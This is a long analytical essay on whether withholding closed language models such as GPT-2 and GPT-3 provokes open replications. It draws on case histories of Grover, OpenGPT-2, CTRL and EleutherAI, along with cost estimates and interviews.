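# Open Replications of Closed Language Models: Does Withholding a Model Provoke Its Spread?

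## What it means to withhold a model, and how others can copy it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text and then writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Since 2019, the companies that build the strongest models have often declined to release them. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026. In the years between, other groups repeatedly built comparable models and put them online for anyone to download. These groups included students, volunteers, a large research collaboration, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

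Some observers conclude that withholding a model to limit harm backfires. They argue that it annoys or alarms other people into copying the model, which puts the capability in more hands than publishing it would have. A sceptic could answer that the copies were coming anyway, or that delaying a copy by a year is still useful. To judge between these views, we need to know what a developer withholds, how outsiders can obtain it, and what outcome to compare the result with.

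### What goes into a model, and what comes out

Building a model takes a method (the design of the network and the recipe for training it), a large collection of text, code that carries out the method, and compute, the processing power that runs the code. The network has many simple processing units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, when the network predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then a lighter stage that fits the model to particular uses. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

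Training a language model produces a set of files full of numbers. Anyone who has the files can run the model, or retrain it for another purpose, for a small fraction of what the developer spent. Someone without them who wants an equivalent model needs the method, code, data and compute to build one. A paper can describe the method, and code and data cost almost nothing to copy once their owner releases them, but each new builder has to buy or borrow compute.

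In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced the spread of models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering skill. Cottier also estimated that disclosing every training setting of such a model saves a copier only about 8% of the compute cost, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%.

### The ways to release a model

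In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and placed the release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No access, and perhaps no word that the model exists | A company's unannounced internal models |
| Paper only | A description and test results | Gopher, from Google's laboratory DeepMind |
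| Access for chosen partners | Use of the model, or a copy of its weights, if the developer approves | Meta's OPT-175B, whose weights researchers could request |
| API access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | GPT-3 |
| Staged release | Small versions first, larger ones later | GPT-2 |
| Open weights | The weights, to download and run | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | GPT-J, from the volunteer group EleutherAI |

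A model is closed as long as its weights are not public, even if millions of people use it through a paid service. If a developer offers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, it can monitor use, set limits and cut customers off. A developer can also restrict either API access or downloads to chosen partners. Solaiman considers this a weak barrier for downloads because researchers share files within their own circles. Weights can also leak during a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

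Developers withhold models to reduce risk, but also to protect subscription revenue, usage data and control of the platform. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that developers keep these private benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

Customers with full paid access can still have good reason to want the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list what scientists lose by working through a company's chat window. The company can change the model without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores on one test of recognising primes shifted by as much as 60%. The company can also retire the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. And scientists cannot separate the language model from the filters and hidden instructions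 the company adds. These problems apply to any closed model, whatever the developer's reason for closing it.

### Why nobody can take weights back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it, restrict it or switch it off, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine. Sites where people share models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. A determined person who saved the file can still post it elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

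Built-in refusals do not last either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how users can remove them at little cost by training the model further on new data, and how well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer little help. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

A developer can therefore publish a withheld model later, but cannot undo publication. Not everyone can run a published model, however. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 linked specialised chips.

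### How a capability spreads

Cottier describes four ways that models spread. In open publication, the developers make the model public or agree to its release. In replication, someone trains a new model from scratch with an identical design and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. In incremental research, someone makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something as good or better. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently.

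Cottier's threshold for replication is strict, and several of the best-known open counterparts don't meet it because their builders changed the design. This matters little when asking whether withholding backfires, since users care what a model can do. It is more important to account for multiple discovery, in which groups develop similar models independently, because this can happen without anyone reacting to a withheld model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, count independent discovery among the factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

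Two other routes fall outside Cottier's four. The first is a leak or theft, which Cottier set aside because it had played no visible part among the models in the study. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though they warn that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The second is distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. This requires a supply of the teacher's outputs, so it is possible when a developer sells API access but not when the developer publishes only a paper.

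These mechanisms also reinforce one another. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, a published dataset, a smaller model or a piece of training software makes the next large model easier to build, even when the developers of the largest models publish no weights.

### The provocation claim as a chain of four links

The claim that withholding provokes copying packs four statements together.

1. Withholding gives some person or group a motive to build an equivalent, or strengthens one they had.
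2. They are able to build it.
3. They publish it.
4. The capability ends up more widely spread than it otherwise would have been.

It is hard to tell why people replicate a withheld model, because developers usually announce a model when they withhold it. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the strongest factor behind the models that followed, ahead of donated compute and free software. People who rush to build a model because they have just learned that it works might have done so even if they could have downloaded the original.

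The ability to copy a model depends mostly on compute and skill, and therefore on sponsors. Publishing the copy is a separate choice, and many developers decide against it. Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class that other organisations developed before Meta shared OPT-175B in 2022, and none of the nine had widely accessible weights. A company that catches up but keeps its model private adds a competitor without making anything available to the public.

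The last link is the hard one, because "otherwise" could mean either that the developer withholds the model and nobody takes offence, or that the developer publishes it. To separate these cases, suppose that an invented company called Larch finishes a model on 1 January 2031 and a much stronger one on 1 January 2033. Suppose also that, if nobody took offence, falling costs and rivals' progress would still lead somebody to publish an equivalent of any withheld Larch model 18 months after Larch finished it.

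| What happens | First model public | Second model public |
|---|---|---|
| Larch publishes the first and withholds the second | 1 January 2031 | 1 July 2034 |
| Larch withholds both and nobody minds | 1 July 2032 | 1 July 2034 |
| Larch withholds both and an angry group copies them | 1 January 2032 | 1 July 2033 |

For the first model alone, the angry group's copy arrives six months sooner than a copy would have without the anger, so withholding did provoke faster copying. The public still waits 12 months longer than if Larch had published. This wait is the delay gained, the time between the day a developer could have published a model and the day the public gets an equivalent. Provocation can shrink the delay for a single model to almost nothing, but not below zero, because publishing would have made the model public on day one.

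Withholding can increase total spread only if something gained in copying one model helps in copying later ones. In the example, the group finishes its first project with trained people, a cleaned dataset, working software and a sponsor. It uses these to copy the second model in six months, a year before the public would have had it if Larch had published the first. By 1 July 2034, the public has had 30 months with the first model and 12 with the second. If Larch had published the first, the public would have had 42 months with the first and none with the second. The total is 42 months either way, so whether withholding backfired depends on how much more harm people can do with the stronger model.

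The group might also publish a third model that Larch would have built much later or never. The public would then have more than Larch could have given it by publishing in 2031.

The backfire depends on two assumptions. The first is that Larch withholds its second model even after publishing its first. If Larch had kept publishing, the second model would have been public on 1 January 2033, before anyone had copied it. The second assumption is that publishing a model doesn't create new builders, which is doubtful. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares phases of the same competitions in which entrants could and could not see the leading solutions, and reports about 2.3 times as many record-setting events when they could. Contests are very different from model releases, but open weights also let many people make small improvements to a leading model they can see. If people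 who had learned to build models from Larch's published one could copy its successor in nine months, the angry group's lead on the second model would drop from a year to three months.

Withholding a model also delays some people more than others, which a single date doesn't show. In Commey's mathematical model, each kind of actor finds a substitute for a withheld model at random, at a steady rate. With the rates Commey uses for illustration, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year, and an ordinary defender, such as a small organisation guarding its own systems, has about a 50% chance. Publishing on day one would raise both to 100%, a larger gain for the defender. But it would also equip unskilled attackers, whom withholding delays most because they have few other ways to get a substitute. Commey therefore declines to conclude that publishing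 is better.

Commey assumes the rates and has actors find their substitutes independently of one another. That independence fails when a copier publishes, because a published copy ends the delay on the same day for everyone who can run it, including unskilled attackers, while a stolen or private copy ends it only for whoever has it.

### Other reasons why someone might build an open copy

When an open equivalent appears after a developer withholds a model, the withholding may have played no part in its development. Every case needs checking against at least five other explanations.

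Falling costs are the simplest explanation for replication. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million in 2020, and that the compute for Meta's comparable run two years later cost $1.7 million. Such a fast drop in cost draws in new developers even if they don't resent the withholding, and it would do the same for published models.

Another motive is commercial catch-up. A rival wants a competing product, and may give the weights away for business reasons. Those Commey lists are to win users, to set a technical standard, or to turn a competitor's expensive product into a cheap commodity. Chip makers and cloud companies also gain when more people train and run models on their machines, so donating compute can be a form of advertising. Prestige motivates universities and start-ups as well as large companies, because matching a famous model brings papers,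 recruits and investors, whether or not the original is available to download.

National policy can lead developers to release open models even when they aren't trying to copy a particular closed one. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities, and Commey treats the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as examples of that policy in industry. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supports open-weight models.

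Several of these can be true of one project. A cloud company may pay for work that volunteers joined because a closed model irritated them, so the volunteers' stated motives explain only part of why the project happened. Better evidence is whether the work began before the developer decided to withhold the model, who paid for the compute, and whether the same people also rebuilt models that anyone could already download.

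## GPT-2's staged release and the students who rebuilt it (2019)

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. A user could type a few opening lines and GPT-2 would continue in the same style for a page or more. It often made mistakes, such as repeating itself or changing the subject for no reason, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, which was far better than earlier models.

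### What OpenAI held back, and why

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, the code for generating text and a paper about the model. It kept the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news articles, impersonations, spam, phishing messages and abusive social media posts.

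OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability to itself. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2, and that withholding the model would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account of the reasoning, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that colleagues had urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two later, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and was startled by how good the output had become. Fear of misuse was only part of the motive, as Cameron also wanted to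 get researchers used to holding models back some years before doing so became really important.

Google influenced the timing. In January 2019 its researchers wrote about a similar network design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron's team expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to set the terms of the debate first. So even before withholding GPT-2 could have provoked anyone, OpenAI was expecting comparable models from rivals.

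In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May, instead of continuing to withhold the larger versions, it began releasing them in stages, to give people time to judge the effects of each. The version released in February had 124 million parameters. One with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November, to headlines like The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). (OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Meanwhile four outside research groups studied the larger versions under agreements that barred them from passing the model on.

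### Grover, a copy built to catch fakes

The first notable response came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, where Rowan Zellers and colleagues looked into using GPT-2 to study machine-written disinformation. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI was offering a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any control over how the model picked its words. This was no use for their research, so they began building their own model in April 2019 and finished in late May.

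*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a language model with the same architecture as GPT-2. Grover comes in three sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Collecting the articles cost $10,000 in cloud credits, and training the largest version for two weeks cost $25,000.

Grover predicted news articles better than GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and the two smaller Grovers scored more than five points lower on news than GPT-2 models of the same size. Users could also specify an article's headline, date and website, which gave them more control over what Grover wrote. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid readers rated its versions more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 versus 2.19 on a three-point scale.

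Zellers and colleagues argued that publishing such models was the best defence against them. To test this, they trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 genuine ones, then had them classify unseen articles. The detector based on Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detector based on another model. They reasoned that if only a few companies had the generator, nobody else could build a detector this accurate.

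There are two difficulties with this. First, 92% accuracy is not very good when most text is genuine. If a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, and its detector gets 92% of each kind right, it will catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag 792 real articles. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Second, in the team's own experiments, a detector trained on a few hundred articles or fewer from the largest Grover did little better than guessing, but adding articles from the next size down raised its accuracy to about 78%. So publishing a smaller version first, as OpenAI did, already gives defenders part of what they need.

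The Grover team was more open than OpenAI but did not release everything at first. They put the training code, the smaller generators and the detectors of every size online, and gave the largest generator to researchers who emailed to ask for it. Zellers vetted these researchers by searching for their names on Google. He told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the model, but some colleagues in the field were, and he didn't want to annoy people. The team did not talk to OpenAI before publishing. In September, when other large models were already public, they released the largest Grover to everyone.

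### The student who changed his mind

On 6 June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy is the clearest case in 2019 of someone provoked by withholding. He described himself as a hacker who distrusted authority, and he assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and frightening, and that copying something scary was much cooler than copying something ordinary. He thought established researchers would feel the opposite and stay away.

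Leahy had never used Google's AI chips or this kind of network before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that the job took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied the rest free, and he later put its value at about $43,000. He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed.

Leahy's copy was worse than he first believed and fell well short of the full GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly blamed too little training data for the gap. If Leahy had released the copy on 1 July, the public would not have received an equivalent of GPT-2. But he had already released a smaller model that was slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter version, the largest OpenAI had published by then.

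Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, and some of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy had a higher opinion of OpenAI and was somewhat more worried about the model, but he still planned to publish.

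Leahy changed his mind after a second call, with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group he admired that works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm. It mattered more that laboratories could take their time over a model they were unsure about without the rest of the field punishing them for it, because one day the model might be really dangerous. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which explained why he would not release his model. The next year he helped found EleutherAI, which set out to copy GPT-3.

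This shows that a resentful copier can be persuaded to change his mind, but the method doesn't scale. Persuading Leahy took hours of senior people's time and worked because he had announced his plans three weeks ahead and happened to respect MIRI, whereas other students could publish without warning.

### OpenGPT-2 and its two price tags

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, a replication of GPT-2. It was the first model of roughly the full GPT-2's quality that anyone could download. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version and noted that nobody had yet made a model of the full size public.

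In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues give reasons similar to the Grover team's. They wanted other researchers to be able to build on a full-size model, and thought such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. They also wanted to show that OpenAI had based its strategy on the false assumption that GPT-2 was hard to copy. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling, and if they could copy it, many others could too. They told Shevlane that they had first hoped to study GPT-2 itself but had not been given access.

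The students adapted the training code that Zellers and colleagues had published for Grover and kept its settings almost unchanged. They had to rebuild the dataset themselves, because OpenAI had described it only briefly. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, then filtered out duplicates and very short texts. They published the result as the OpenWebText corpus so that other groups would not have to repeat the work. On most datasets, their model's perplexity was a little worse than the full GPT-2's and better than that of the 774-million-parameter version. The students had emailed the researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions and got no reply, and they did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

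The project's cost is given as either about $50,000 or $500,000. The lower figure is the price of the cloud computing for a single training run with the students' code, and the higher is the value of all the free computing the project used. Gokaslan and Cohen trained ten models, changing the dataset or some other ingredient each time, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the $500,000 was therefore wasted. The students' post originally gave the higher figure, but they removed it after a reader asked whether "you can too" meant anyone with half a million dollars to spare.

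The lower figure is the better guide to who could have copied GPT-2, and it may still be too high. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by letting one run go on for more than a month. A small company or a well-off hobbyist could have afforded that, and so could the propagandists OpenAI was worried about.

### CTRL

In September, researchers at the business-software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. Some critics of OpenAI had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist. CTRL removed that obstacle by letting users choose the style of the text, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories.

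The Salesforce researchers argued that they should publish CTRL because other scientists needed the model to check their results and defenders needed it to prepare for misuse. They also thought that scientists' voluntary restraint was an inadequate way to govern the technology. They consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum that includes the large AI companies, but did not consult OpenAI's policy team. They asked that nobody use the software to promote violence or hatred, and acknowledged that the request had no legal force. Shevlane estimates that the computing for a model of GPT-2's size cost $25,000 to $50,000, and CTRL was only a little bigger.

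### Why Google paid

All four projects ran on Google's cloud computing service, and Google gave Leahy and the Brown students their computing free. Google wanted to sell time on its own AI chips (TPUs), which competed with the graphics processors (GPUs) of NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, and it had nothing to gain from embarrassing OpenAI.

Code for training a large model has to suit the chips it runs on, so if the first public code for a GPT-2-sized model runs on Google's TPUs, anyone building on it will find it easiest to rent TPUs too. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a while in 2019, training such a model took much less programming on TPUs than on NVIDIA's chips. Google wanted researchers to publish papers that demonstrated this, because companies that followed the papers would have to pay for TPUs. The advantage lasted until August, when NVIDIA published Megatron, its own code for models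 like GPT-2.

Google's staff took an active part in providing the computing power. Leahy had given up because the chips he had been lent didn't have enough memory. When the team that ran the free programme asked him for feedback, he mentioned his project, and they offered him a far larger machine. The Brown students had no success with the programme's website, then reached the programme's head through someone at their university. By then Google was warier and asked them to publish quietly, because the attention Leahy had attracted could easily have turned into a story about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

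OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2's weights in February gave students some of their motive to copy the model. The means came from a rivalry between two chip suppliers that would have continued whatever OpenAI did, though the publicity around GPT-2 made copying it a better advertisement for their chips. If OpenAI had published the weights then, students would have had much less reason to train a GPT-2 from scratch on anyone's chips.

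### The groups that held back

By 20 August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them kept their largest models private.

- Hugging Face, a company that strongly favours open AI, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair, given how much they had borrowed from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway.
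- AI21, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news, but followed its lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem.
- NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and withheld the weights. Cameron put this down to fear of bad publicity. NVIDIA did publish the training code, and Gokaslan joked that with it and enough money a high-school student could train a GPT-2.
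- Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detecting machine-written text, and did not publish it.

Shevlane thinks companies appear so often in this list partly because they can review papers before publication and have lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal. Several also had policy staff who knew their counterparts at OpenAI. A university has little power to stop a student from putting a file online. Shevlane also suspects that academic incentives worked against OpenAI, because its claim that large language models were dangerous was worth researching, and the obvious way to test it was to build one.

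### How much time the delay bought

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2.

| Date in 2019 | What anyone could download | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | |
| May | GPT-2, 355 million | 3 months |
| Late May | Grover's training code, smaller generators and all its detectors | 3½ months |
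| 20 August | GPT-2, 774 million | 6 months |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion | 6 months |
| September | CTRL, 1.6 billion, and the largest Grover, 1.5 billion | 7 months |
| 5 November | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | nearly 9 months |

The lower end of Shevlane's range fits Grover, if we assume that a determined person could have obtained the largest version by sending Zellers a plausible email, or trained one from the published code. The upper end fits CTRL. If we count only free downloads of general-purpose models as good as GPT-2, OpenGPT-2 came first, and the delay gained was just over six months. If nobody had published a copy and OpenAI had kept to the same timetable, the public would have waited until 5 November, so by this measure the copies shortened the delay by about two and a half months.

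Shevlane interviewed Zellers, Leahy and Gokaslan about their own decisions, so we can be fairly confident about what they did and whom they contacted. We can be less sure of their motives, since people tend to tell a neater story in hindsight. Shevlane had much less evidence on why the companies held back. He could not interview the researchers behind several models that Google, Microsoft and Facebook quietly withheld, and for NVIDIA and Microsoft he relied on Cameron, who had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked.

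Even so, the interviews suggest that irritation was a weaker force than lack of access. Only Leahy was drawn by the mystique. The Grover team and the Brown students wanted a large model for research, and built one when they couldn't get OpenAI's. Shevlane sees a direct connection between their lack of access and their decision to build. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had urged OpenAI to give the full model to academics. That might well have prevented both projects, though one of the academics could have leaked the model. OpenAI instead chose to work with four groups.

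### Whether the copies hurried OpenAI

OpenAI's public position was that other groups' models had not prompted it to release the full GPT-2. When it published the full model, OpenAI wrote that it had stuck to its original plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Cameron gave Shevlane a slightly different account, saying that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

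On 20 August, before OpenGPT-2 was public, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model in a few months, and it did so eleven weeks later. The copies probably removed a reason to hesitate, but there is little sign that they changed the release date. The prospect of copying had also been a factor in May, when OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version partly because, it said, many groups could already train something similar.

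By November, OpenAI had other grounds for releasing the full model. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version already public. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Clark, who later left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, looked back on the episode in an essay discussed in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He compared it to a familiar problem for financial traders, who can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

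### What retraining GPT-2 costs now

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later calculated that GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000, using 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. In a note that Willison (2026) reposted on 31 January 2026, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours, on one machine with eight NVIDIA chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

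If the price had fallen steadily, the run would have cost about $17,000 in 2020 and $7,000 in 2021, so GPT-2 would not have stayed out of reach for long even if Google had given nothing away. By March 2026, contributors to Karpathy's project had cut the time to 2.02 hours, or about $48 at the same hourly price. Apidog, a software company, reports a further record of 1.65 hours, or about $40.

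## GPT-3 and EleutherAI (2020–2023)

In May 2020, about six months after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper on its successor, GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design but 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI used over 100 times as much compute to train it. To get GPT-2 to do a particular job, people usually had to train it further on examples of that job. With the extra size, GPT-3 often needed only a one-sentence description and an example or two. In one case that Shevlane takes from the paper, the user asks for a translation into French, shows that "sea otter" becomes "loutre de mer", and types "cheese" for GPT-3 to translate. GPT-3 also answered trivia questions, corrected grammar and wrote fake news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones.

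### What OpenAI sold and what it kept

OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper. Cameron, the senior employee who had worried about GPT-2, told Shevlane that the delay was a response to concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the wide range of abilities that people have. Cameron thought a few months hardly counted, and found the wait nerve-racking because a rival could have published first. OpenAI also deliberately made the paper dull, filling it with graphs and analysis, and announced it without a blog post.

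OpenAI's commercial API started as an internal tool, which researchers built early in 2020 so that more of their colleagues could try GPT-3. People soon noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money helped that relationship.

OpenAI opened the API to approved customers on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas an API could also serve small firms. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. Its staff reviewed each customer's product before launch, cut off anyone using GPT-3 for spam, harassment or covert propaganda, and were wary of products that let people generate unlimited text on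 any subject. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, which began with very few places.

On 22 September, Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3 for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) stressed that nothing would change for API customers, but Microsoft now had access to the model that no researcher could get. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI and EleutherAI Foster Open-Source Text Generators* (2021), Microsoft had unique access to the underlying code, while more than 300 apps used the API and generated 4.5 billion words a day.

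OpenAI had talked about harm when it withheld GPT-2, but its list of reasons for releasing GPT-3 through an API put revenue first and misuse last. This made it easier for critics to suspect that safety was an excuse. The API also drew the attention that the dull paper had not. In mid-July, early customers began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, and the most popular showed it writing working code. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July and found that mentions of GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. GPT-3 became famous nearly two months after OpenAI published the paper, because people with access showed others what it could do.

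### Compute as a barrier to copying

Students had copied GPT-2 within six months, but Shevlane argues that a "compute moat" put OpenAI in a much stronger position with GPT-3. If training a model costs more than most people can raise, only a few organisations can build one. As long as each of them sells access under rules and keeps the weights private, people who want to misuse the model cannot get an unrestricted one elsewhere. A laboratory can therefore limit misuse without a monopoly, provided its rivals are similarly careful.

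This is Shevlane's reading, and he doesn't claim that OpenAI's managers planned it this way. He allows that they may have chosen the API for business reasons and got the protection against misuse as a bonus. One employee, whom he calls Robin, did see it in similar terms, considering compute the scarcest ingredient in GPT-3 and describing models as "basically like compressed compute".

GPT-2 took about 2.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³. Google could give a student enough free computing to train GPT-2, but GPT-3 needed too much for a casual favour. Robin expected the gap to widen if training costs went from millions of dollars to billions, but Cameron called the moat "tiny" and expected it to last a year at most.

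When Shevlane finished writing in February 2022, nobody had published an open equivalent of the full GPT-3. Two start-ups, Cohere in Canada and AI21 in Israel, had trained similar models, but both sold access through an API with rules much like OpenAI's. AI21's terms of use mistakenly linked to OpenAI's charter in many places where they named AI21.

GPT-3's size also made its weights less tempting. Leahy, the student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most people who wanted to try the model were better off using the API, which probably reduced the pressure on OpenAI to publish the weights.

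### How EleutherAI began

Leahy jokingly suggested on a chat server that people should "give OpenAI a run for their money", according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. Someone replied that they should do it "unironically". In July 2020, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own Discord server. They first named it LibreAI, then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Anyone could join, and most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Leahy told VentureBeat that copying GPT-3 was very hard but possible for a group of smart people with "unreasonable amounts of computer hardware".

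Phang, Bradley and colleagues explain in *EleutherAI* (2022) that the group's members wanted the public to have a model about as capable as GPT-3 to use, study and criticise, so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. Stella Biderman, who later ran the group, similarly told US senators in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023) that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was stifling research into its abilities, limits and biases.

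Those are polished versions, written after the group had succeeded. The retrospective that EleutherAI (2021) published on its first birthday is less dignified. The founders had free Google chips left over from Leahy's work on GPT-2, had little else to do during the pandemic, and did not expect to get far. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, recalled arriving as "one of the salty people" still waiting for access to the API.

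The group had a real grievance about access, but its members were also motivated by boredom and fun. The exclusive licence cannot have started the project, because Microsoft announced it two months after the founders set up their server, but it may have made the project easier to sell to sponsors.

### What the volunteers built

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text or described it fully, so EleutherAI first had to assemble its own. Dozens of volunteers spent months on the dataset, which they called the Pile and published on 1 January 2021. EleutherAI described it as 825 GiB of text from 22 sources.

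Hardware was the bigger problem. Google's free programme could not supply enough of its chips for long enough to train a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 the team was ready to give up on that goal. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company with many NVIDIA GPUs, got in touch. It wanted to start renting computers to people who train AI models but had no machine-learning engineers, so it offered the volunteers free GPUs in return for testing the hardware and advising on what to buy.

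Biderman described the terms to members the day after the Pile came out. EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, produce a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. She added that CoreWeave was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Her remark is the best evidence that the way OpenAI handled GPT-3 influenced a sponsor, though a new cloud company would have wanted skilled testers and publicity anyway.

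| Released | Model | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's size | Free hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | up to 1.5% | Google |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion | 3.4% | Google |
| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 11% | CoreWeave |

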